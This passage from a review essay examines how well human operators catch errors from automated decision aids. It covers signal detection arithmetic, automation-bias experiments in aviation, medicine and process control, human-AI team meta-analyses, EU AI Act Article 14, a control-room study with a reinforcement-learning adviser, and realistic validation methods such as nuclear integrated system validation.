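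An interface can move the threshold without making operators better at recognising errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can hide such a shift. It reports that "hypothesis-driven" interfaces, which help people weigh the evidence for different options instead of recommending one, leave the threshold about where it is without AI. TenneT's GridOptions works in a similar way.

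The number of planted errors limits the precision of all these figures. If an operator catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 19% to 64%. Even if the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, d′ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0, and adding more correct recommendations would not narrow that range. Planting more errors would narrow it, but would also make errors more common than in real work, which can change how well people detect them.

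A perfect score causes a separate problem, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. The usual correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies, replaces 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. An operator who catches all of 6 planted errors gets a hit rate of 0.92, and one who catches all of 20 gets 0.975. The highest possible d′ therefore depends on how many errors the researchers planted, so studies with different numbers of planted errors are hard to compare.

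### Weighting the errors by harm

Counting right answers gives every error equal weight. Suppose instead that accepting a dangerous switching plan does 10 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The algorithm alone then causes 20 × 10 = 200 units of harm, and the operator and algorithm together cause 12 × 10 + 9 = 129, about a third less. The operator prevents 8 dangerous plans from being accepted but rejects 9 sound ones, so the pair causes less harm than the algorithm alone whenever accepting a dangerous plan does more than 9/8 as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

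The costs also determine where the operator should set the threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on the payoffs. The operator should reject a recommendation when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

β = (number right / number wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right one / cost of accepting a wrong one)

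If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, β is 9. If it is 10 times as harmful, β is 0.9. The table shows how an operator with the same d′ of 1.4 would perform at each threshold, with counts rounded to whole recommendations.

| | Errors caught, of 20 | Right ones rejected, of 180 | Right outcomes, of 200 | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
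| Operator in the example | 8 | 9 | 179 | 129 |
| Best threshold for accuracy | 4 | 2 | 182 | 162 |
| Best threshold for harm | 16 | 48 | 148 | 88 |

This operator would get the most answers right by letting 16 of the 20 errors through, but would do the least harm by rejecting more than a quarter of the sound plans, which lowers accuracy to 74%. An experiment that reports only accuracy could therefore favour the more dangerous way of working. Researchers should state how much harm they assign to each kind of mistake before they see the results, because those weights can decide which arrangement scores better.

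### Automation bias in aviation and process control

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it by having pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today (2000) reported that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Ignoring a real fire can be much worse than losing one engine, which justifies some caution but does not explain a failure to use the other indicators if there was time to check them.

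*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a more controlled comparison. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that indicated when and how to respond. It gave no prompt for six events and wrong directions for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right.

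| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score but led students to make errors that unaided students hardly ever made. The aid alone would have scored 88, so the students added less than one correct response in 100. As in the example with 200 recommendations, they corrected some of the algorithm's errors and replaced about as many of its right answers with wrong ones. Students thought, on average, that 82% of the aid's directions were correct when 94% were, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong directions.

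Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students operate a simulated life-support system, a task similar to control-room work. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the student had to identify the fault and order a repair. After several hours of training, 14 students worked without an aid, and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students to check each diagnosis before acting on it, but 18 of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong one. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

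Of the 18 students who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so a record of which screens they opened would have shown a complete check. These 11 spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, and it resembles the case of the drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it.

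The aid was still useful overall. When its diagnosis was correct, students identified nearly 100% of faults, compared with about 91% without it. Over all 19 faults, the aid alone was right 95% of the time, and students using it could have been right up to 98% of the time, which is better than either the aid or the students alone. On these figures, the aid would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses were wrong. The limit may be higher in practice, because people who see more failures may check more carefully.

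The share of people misled varies widely even on similar tasks. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with rates of 21% and 75%. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Accurate aids improved the pilots' decisions, and inaccurate ones made them worse than they were with no aid. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only identified the type of icing.

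### Whether training and experience protect people

Students may check less carefully than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the three positive studies that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may arise because participants had no incentive to check.

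An algorithm's errors easily mislead some experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made the drop larger, although users of a reliable algorithm would also get a run of correct advice.

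The newest experiments with professionals come largely from medicine, and their results conflict. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than wrong advice. A nurse with a short case description may have no independent way to check a recommendation, whereas a dermatologist can examine the image. Plant operators could resemble either group, depending on whether they can check the algorithm's output against readings the algorithm does not control.

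*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises research in which pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but also rejected having to review every recommendation. Another study it summarises found that over-reliance grew with repeated use, so measurements from a single session may underestimate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working on an annotation task corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

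### Human and algorithm together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison of people, algorithms and the two working together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

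| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, pairs therefore did better than people alone but worse than the better partner. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, where people outperformed the AI by 81% to 73%, the pair was right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the algorithm. This is discouraging for control rooms, where engineers often install an algorithm because it outperforms the operator.

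The baseline is slightly unfair to human-AI pairs because the better partner is chosen after the experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If the human and the AI were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher score would be about 0.11 standard deviations too high on average. This bias shrinks as the gap between the partners widens, so it is unlikely to explain the loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

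Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Human-AI pairs again performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, from the 171 results that also measured the AI alone). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. The 2024 analysis therefore applies more closely to conventional decision aids, though few of its experiments resemble a control room.

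The two analyses are good evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve accuracy. But neither weights errors by harm, so they can't show whether catching a few catastrophic errors makes up for many small mistakes. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person, and the operator with 179 right answers would have counted against them.

### Proposed remedies

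Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence that they help is weak. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well pairs performed. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002), but the comparison is exploratory, and people can improve by accepting more correct advice without catching more errors. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting passages of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance.

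*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to a decision aid. When the aid displayed its confidence or reflective questions, people followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. When it displayed its past performance, they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Participants used the plain aid first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Displaying confidence helps only if the algorithm's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which engineers cannot assume for a neural network in conditions unlike its training data.

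A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports requiring people to make a decision before they see the advice. This takes time, so it could suit a grid operator planning tomorrow's switching but not a pilot with seconds to act. Researchers should also measure whether people who have committed to an answer reject correct advice more often.

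Warnings and training have produced mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit, but 43% of the students in the life-support experiment followed the wrong diagnosis despite a warning. In a second NASA experiment, Skitka tested 48 students alone and 48 pairs. Some learned that they must verify the aid's directions, some had a lesson on automation bias, and half saw the word "Verify" with every direction. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of 6, and neither the training, the prompt, nor a second crew member significantly reduced them. With groups of 48, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one error in six or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

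Experiencing an aid's failures during training seems to help people with the particular kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms during training. These participants later made fewer omission errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others did. Training would therefore have to include both wrong and missing recommendations.

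Sterz and colleagues describe another approach, in which the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise, the operator chooses from the set. This raised accuracy on certain tasks, but an operator restricted to the set cannot correct the error when it leaves out the right answer.

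### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

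The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle and aviation rules.

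Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch and no maximum share of correct outputs that they may reject. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take far more resources. The NASA results are a reason to doubt a checklist based on awareness, since they showed no significant reduction in omission errors from a lesson on automation bias.

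A pass mark would need to limit both over-reliance and under-reliance. As with the 90% threshold for car drivers, showing that operators catch at least 90% of errors would require them to catch 29 in a row. The limit on needless rejections would depend on their consequences, which differ greatly between a grid operator who has hours to find another plan and a pilot who has seconds.

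## A control-room experiment with a reinforcement-learning adviser

Most of the aids in those experiments were scripted or gave a simple diagnosis. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partners instead had people run a simulated formaldehyde plant with advice from a reinforcement-learning agent. The adviser made people faster in all of their analyses, but did not consistently improve their performance.

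### How the adviser works

The main part of the adviser is a *dynamic influence diagram*, a probabilistic model of the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built it from physical equations and expert knowledge, as they describe in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. From the current readings and settings, the model predicts quantities such as the tank pressure up to ten time steps ahead. It weights the severity of each possible outcome, such as an imploding tank, by the outcome's probability, and recommends the action with the best expected result.

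The model finds faults by looking for readings that do not fit together. For readings ε₁ to εₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [*P*(ε₁) × … × *P*(εₙ) / *P*(ε₁, …, εₙ)]

A positive value means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose a valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow through it is very low 5% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is ln(0.045 / 0.001), or about 3.8. The model then tests whether a fault would explain the readings. If the valve's controller is broken 0.1% of the time, and all three conditions are true 0.08% of the time, adding the fault lowers the conflict to ln(0.000045 / 0.0008), or about −2.9. Because this value is negative, the fault explains the readings, and the model reports a broken controller.

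The diagnosis activates a reinforcement-learning agent trained for that fault. Its reward falls as the process variables move away from their set points, so it learns to bring the plant back to normal. The agent proposes an exact setting, for example for the nitrogen valve, whereas the influence diagram can only recommend a range because it divides every quantity into intervals. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, use the range as a safety check. The operator sees the agent's setting if it falls within the range, and otherwise sees only the range and the relevant step of the procedure.

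The check can stop an agent that proposes an extreme setting, but it will not catch a wrong setting within the range. It also gives little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the same model chooses the agent and sets the range.

The developers knew which faults the participants would face. For the most difficult scenario, they considered modelling the whole process infeasible, so they built a smaller model for that scenario alone. The experiment therefore tests an adviser on faults it was designed for, but a real plant would also produce others.

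### Participants and scenarios

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. They divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87. Each group had one more form of support than the one before:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | Adviser | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No | 22 |
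| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes | 21 |

The simulator has 80 alarms, plus nuisance alarms the operator should ignore. Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator must switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.

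The third scenario produces a flood of alarms. A fault in the cooling system threatens to overheat the reactor, and only a worker out in the plant can repair the fault. The control-room operator has to control the reactor temperature until the 18th minute, when the researchers assume the repair is complete.

### From logs to scores

The simulator recorded every alarm and control action. The researchers calculated the scores from these logs:

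| Score | Two tank scenarios | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | From the fault to switching the nitrogen valve to manual | Time taken to switch the cooling water to manual |
| Response time | From the fault to the last valve adjustment, or to the switch to the backup supply | Time of the last action before the temperature spikes, up to 1,080 seconds |
| Recovery time | From the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears | Not used |
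| Accuracy | Squared difference between the operator's setting and the middle of the range in the procedure | The same, for the cooling system |
| Consequence | From 1 (safe) to 5 (the tank implodes) | From 1 (safe) to 5 (the reactor overheats) |
| Error | The pressure is not recovering by the end, or the plant shuts down | The reactor reaches its highest temperature alarm |

Response time is easy to misread because shorter is better in the tank scenarios but longer is better in the flood, where it measures how long the operator kept the reactor under control. Even Amazu and colleagues describe group 2's longer response times in the flood as a drawback.

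The accuracy score compares the operator's setting with a fixed value from the procedure, although the best setting changes with the state of the plant. An operator who correctly followed the agent could therefore score as inaccurate. The researchers also replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which means a perfect setting if the score is a squared difference, as they define it.

### What the adviser changed

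Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the adviser, so comparing them isolates its effect. The table gives the *p*-values, and every value below 0.05 reflects a better result with the adviser.

| Score | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.153 |
| Recovery time | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | – |
| Number of alarms | < 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.386 |
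| Accuracy | 0.202 | 0.001 | 0.629 |
| Consequence | 1 | 0.004 | 0.276 |
| Error rate | 1 | 1 | 0.176 |

The adviser clearly made people faster in the tank scenarios, partly because it could diagnose the fault before the first alarm, while group 3 had to wait for the alarm and then find the right procedure. This is an advantage as long as the diagnosis is correct.

In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. The adviser may still have affected errors. Based on the researchers' two models, described below, the groups' success rates were between 31% and 45%. At such rates, a *p*-value of 0.176 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points between the groups, which could matter greatly in a real plant. With 21 people per group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the adviser raised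 the success rate by about 40 points.

The number of tests is also a concern. Amazu and colleagues list 96 across the three comparisons of neighbouring groups. About five would be significant by chance even if no form of support had any effect, but 25 were. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0005. Eight results pass, all for the adviser in the tank scenarios. They include the faster reactions and recoveries but neither accuracy nor consequence. The correction is strict because many of the scores are related, but it shows which findings are secure.

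Prioritising the alarms produced the only significant change in error rate, with group 2 making fewer errors than group 1 in the flood (*p* = 0.034). The difference is no longer significant after the correction, but it is worth testing again because sorting alarms is much simpler than building a reinforcement-learning adviser.

### Predicting failure from the logs

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from the logs which participants would fail, using logistic regression and a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network estimates the probability of failure from the logged scores and allows for some dependence between them. It was right 89.5% of the time in repeated tests on runs left out of the training data. The logistic regression was right 86% of the time, but the paper describes no such tests for it.

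Most of that accuracy comes from information about which scenario was run, because nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario and most people failed in the flood. The table compares the Bayesian network with two simpler rules on a typical test set of 82 runs, of which 23 were failures. The figures for the second rule are estimates based on the network's success rates for each scenario.

| Rule | Failures caught, of 23 | False warnings, of 59 | Accuracy |
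|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict failure | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| Predict failure in every flood | About 18 | About 10 | 82% |
| Bayesian network | 18 | 3 | 90% |

The behavioural data therefore reduced false warnings but did not catch more failures than a rule based on the scenario alone.

Even this improvement may not be available in real time. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms over the whole run, which nobody knows until the run ends. That number is also partly a result of failure, because an error in the flood means the reactor has reached its highest temperature alarm, which adds to the count. A fairer test would use only the data from, say, the first five minutes to predict what happens afterwards.

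The adviser's best-supported benefit was faster reactions and recoveries, but reaction time did not help predict failure in either model. Speed is therefore a poor proxy for safety here, as it is in driver takeovers.

The two models also disagree about how well the groups coped with the flood:

| Estimated success in the flood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
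| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The people with the adviser come third in one model and first in the other. Much of this difference is probably due to the logistic regression, which codes the groups as a single number from 1 to 4 with one coefficient. This pushes its estimates towards steady improvement from each group to the next, so it can't represent an adviser that helps in the tank scenarios but harms performance in the flood. The Bayesian network's order is more believable because it can represent such an effect, although its estimates are based on only 21 to 23 people per group. Neither model is good evidence that the adviser reduced errors in the flood.

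Adding questionnaire results did not improve the accuracy of the logistic regression, which was 84% with the NASA-TLX and SART scores selected as predictors. Participants filled in these questionnaires after each scenario, when many would have known whether they had failed.

Abbas and colleagues report a higher figure, 95.8%, for predicting failure in the flood with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. Their model used the logs as they developed over time, which is closer to what a control room would need. But the paper describes no test on participants left out of the training data, so the figure may partly reflect how well the model fitted the people it was trained on.

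### Why the 2024 analysis differs

Abbas and colleagues compared two groups that match groups 3 and 4, since both had procedures on screen and only one had the adviser. On average, people with the adviser reacted, responded and recovered faster, and reported a lower workload. But their overall performance was lower, as were their SART and SPAM scores, which the researchers interpret as lower situation awareness.

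The paper is inconsistent about the last two findings. It reports in its abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased situation awareness, but reports the opposite in its results and discussion. It also states in the discussion that overall performance was better with the adviser. The number of participants is unclear too, because the paper gives a total of 47 but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

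Pooling the scenarios could explain part of the conflict with the 2025 analysis. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 within each scenario, then averaged it across the three scenarios for each participant. An adviser that helps a little in the tank scenarios and does more harm in the flood would then appear harmful overall. The 2025 analysis keeps the scenarios separate and reports better overall performance with the adviser in both tank scenarios, but it does not test overall performance in the flood.

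Averaging is even more misleading when a high score is good in one scenario and bad in another. Suppose a skilled participant has rescaled response times of 0.1 and 0.1 in the tank scenarios and 1.0 in the flood, after acting quickly and then keeping the reactor under control to the end. A less skilled participant with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 would have the same average, 0.4. If Abbas and colleagues scored the flood as the 2025 analysis does, their average response time is a poor measure of performance.

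Rescaling can also change how much each scenario counts. If four people recover in 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 seconds, their rescaled times are 0, 0.06, 0.11 and 1. The one very slow time leaves the other three within 0.11 of each other, so this scenario has little influence on how those three people compare on average.

The finding of lower overall performance is puzzling because the paper grades overall performance as optimal, good or poor according to recovery time, and a group that recovers faster should normally get better grades. Pooling might have reversed the result, or the researchers might have coded "optimal" as 1 and "poor" as 3, so that a lower number means better performance. Such coding would also explain why the discussion says that the adviser improved performance. Until someone checks the coding, this finding deserves little weight.

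The evidence for lower situation awareness is somewhat stronger. The 2025 analysis does not compare awareness between the groups, so it does not contradict this finding. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report that awareness may fall when operators depend too much on the adviser. Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, which is a plausible reason for the lower awareness. But SART largely measures how confident and busy people felt, and the 2024 comparison reports averages without significance tests.

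Within the group that had the adviser, people who followed the agent's settings more closely had higher SPAM scores, which complicates the idea that following advice lowers awareness. This does not show that following the advice raised their awareness, because more attentive people may both follow changing advice better and know more about the plant.

The team has published data from the experiment, so other researchers could resolve much of this conflict by repeating the 2024 comparison for each scenario separately and checking the direction of every score.

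### Advice that was assumed to be right

The most important limitation is that Abbas and colleagues treat the adviser as correct. They describe its suggestions as "ideally optimal" and count any deviation from them as a human error. An operator who correctly rejected a dangerous setting would score worse than one who accepted it.

The researchers support this assumption by noting that participants who deviated more from the agent's settings had worse results. Slow reactions could produce the same pattern, even if the advice were mediocre. A participant who takes three minutes to notice a fault spends those minutes far from the suggested setting and also recovers late.

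*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the journal version of the paper, makes the stronger claim that the best way to restore the plant is to follow the agent exactly or let it act alone. If so, the experiment needed a fifth condition in which the agent controlled the plant alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the many failures in the flood came from the advice or from how people carried it out.

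There is good reason to suspect the second explanation, because the agent's recommended cooling setting rises and falls in a wave during the flood, and the operator has to keep changing the setting while also dealing with alarms. An operator who follows a regular wave with a delay can do worse than one who holds the setting at the wave's average. If the delay is a fraction *d* of a full cycle, the largest gap between the recommended and actual settings is 2 sin(π*d*) times the height of the wave above its average. Holding the setting at the average gives a largest gap equal to that height. Following the advice is therefore worse by this measure once the delay exceeds one-sixth of a cycle, or 10 seconds for a wave that repeats every minute. Abbas and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that future versions of the agent account for human delay.

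Treating the advice as correct also makes careful checking look like a weakness. Abbas and colleagues compared pairs of participants who used the adviser differently. One participant, who checked its suggestions against the on-screen procedures, recovered more slowly and had more alarms and worse consequences than one who relied on the adviser and its exact settings. A single pair is weak evidence, but this result would be expected when the advice is always treated as right, because checking takes time and helps only when there is an error to find.

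The short sessions also limit what the experiment can show about monitoring. In the tank scenarios, the fault occurred 60 seconds after the start, so participants had no time to become bored, lose track of the plant or build up trust over weeks of correct advice. Most participants were students with little control-room experience, who might follow an adviser more readily than someone who knows the plant well.

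The experiment included no seeded errors, so it provides no estimate of over-reliance or the conditional failure probability. A follow-up could use the same simulator and add wrong settings to some runs. The most useful wrong settings would be within the influence diagram's range, because the automatic check cannot stop those and only the operator can.

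## Testing under realistic operating conditions

The students who ran the simulated formaldehyde plant knew that something would soon go wrong. An operator in a real plant may wait months for a serious fault and then face it at four in the morning with dozens of alarms sounding. Error rates from the simulation are a poor guide to error rates in a real plant unless the test reproduced the features of real work that change performance.

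### What realism consists of

The experiments already described give some evidence on seven of the eight features of operating conditions that matter most. The exception is fatigue, because researchers usually test rested people. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, kept 40 people awake for 28 hours. After 17 hours, the participants did as badly on a hand-eye tracking task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

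| Feature of real work | Evidence that it changes performance | Likely error if a test leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical setting | Ordinary drivers took over faster on real roads than in simulators | Takeover times too long |
| Trained operators | Experts doing their own work showed weaker automation bias than other participants, or none | Over-reliance too high |
| Long uneventful periods | People could not watch a nearly static display effectively for more than about half an hour | Too few missed faults |
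| Rare faults | People missed more targets when targets were rare | Too few missed faults |
| Competing alarms | Nearly all the students handled a single failed control, but most failed in the alarm flood | Too few errors |
| Fatigue | Long wakefulness impaired people about as much as moderate drinking | Too few errors |
| Teamwork | A colleague may catch an error or share it, and in a NASA experiment pairs missed about as many events as individuals | Could go either way |
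| Real consequences | People with nothing at stake may not bother to check, while people under observation may try harder than usual | Could go either way |

An unrealistic test can make operators look better or worse than they are. A short experiment with students may exaggerate over-reliance because they are novices, but it may also understate it because they have had no time to grow complacent, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel. Some of the comparisons also change more than one factor, such as the alarm flood, which involved a harder fault as well as more alarms.

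### Rare faults

Researchers usually plant many errors so that each participant provides enough data. The physicians described earlier received 3 wrong recommendations out of 12, and the radiologists received 12 out of 50, whereas a good algorithm might be wrong once in 1,000 cases.

Signal detection theory predicts that this difference will matter a great deal. Take the grid operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.4, who treats accepting a wrong plan as 10 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. If the operator always sets the best threshold for the circumstances, the results are:

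| Share of plans that are wrong | Wrong plans caught | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Less than 0.01% |

The operator's ability to recognise a bad plan is the same in every row. When bad plans are rare, most suspicious-looking plans are sound, so an operator who wants to minimise harm lets nearly every plan through. This operator would catch 78% of bad plans in an experiment where one plan in 10 is bad, but only 17% in a job where one in 100 is bad.

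Real people seem to adjust in the same direction, but less than this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of those misses were probably hasty key presses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Operators can do this in some tasks, such as planning the next day's switching on a power grid, but not in others, such as driving.

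Rarity also changes what people expect the machine to do. The drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track had seen it but expected the car to handle it, so a change in their threshold for noticing things would not explain the collisions.

In the most realistic design, each participant encounters a single unannounced fault after the system has behaved correctly for a long time. To estimate the share of operators who catch the fault to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 operators, each of whom can take part only once because a second fault would not be a surprise. An alternative that needs fewer operators is to measure sensitivity with frequent faults and then calculate how many the operator would catch at a realistic frequency. This assumes that a bored operator is as sensitive as a busy one, which is doubtful.

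### Five places to test

| Setting | What researchers control | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | The fault, its timing, the advice and the workload | The real interface, experienced crews, danger |
| Full-scope simulator | The same, with the real controls and a full crew | Boredom, surprise, the cost of a needless shutdown |
| Test track | The hazard and its timing, in a moving vehicle | Ordinary traffic, months of routine, obstacles that could hurt someone |
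| Supervised field trial | The route, the staff and their instructions | Hazards too rare to appear during the trial, users who are not paid to watch |
| Operating records | Almost nothing | Successful interventions, near misses, the operator's reasons |

More realistic test settings usually give researchers less control, so the settings work better in combination. Cameras in a field trial can show how long operators look away from the road. Researchers can then reproduce that pattern in a simulator and introduce a hazard that would be too dangerous to stage in traffic. A company can use the simulator results to decide which events to look for in its operating records.

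### Validating a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulation has turned many of these requirements into a procedure. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing the human side of control-room designs, calls it *integrated system validation* because it tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. It builds on work for the NRC by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*. The company first checks that the design provides every display and control that the crew's tasks require and that these follow the design guidelines. It then tests the whole system with real crews:

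1. Sample the operating conditions. These include normal operation, accidents, failures of sensors and automation, and the loss of alarms or displays. They also include heavy workload, a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period and, as far as possible, fatigue.
2. Write each scenario in detail, with the plant's initial state, the timing of every failure, the staffing and scripted replies from people outside the control room.
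3. Build a simulator that matches the plant, down to the background noise and the delays in the data. It should include controls that no scenario needs, because neighbouring controls can affect how people use the ones they do need.
4. Recruit licensed operators, and test crews of the minimum, normal and maximum size. Exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for being good.
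5. Train the crews until their performance stops changing from trial to trial, but not on the test scenarios themselves.
6. Choose the measures and their acceptance criteria in advance. *Pass/fail measures* decide whether the design is acceptable, and *diagnostic measures* help to explain what went wrong.
7. Give each crew a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. The validation team must have had no part in the design.
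8. Compare the results with the criteria, leaving a margin because real performance may vary more than test performance. The company must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted.

The company must not favour scenarios that are easy to run, familiar or certain to end well. It should also include problems that written procedures do not fully cover. The NRC's example is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors have also failed. The crew then lacks the clearest sign of the leak and has to infer it from slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes.

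These tests are much closer to real work than most of the experiments in earlier sections, but the crews still know they are being tested. The NRC warns that participants may try to excel because someone is watching, or give the answers they think the testers want. It also notes that a test may lack the conflict between production and safety. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive at a real reactor, but a crew loses nothing by shutting down a simulated one.

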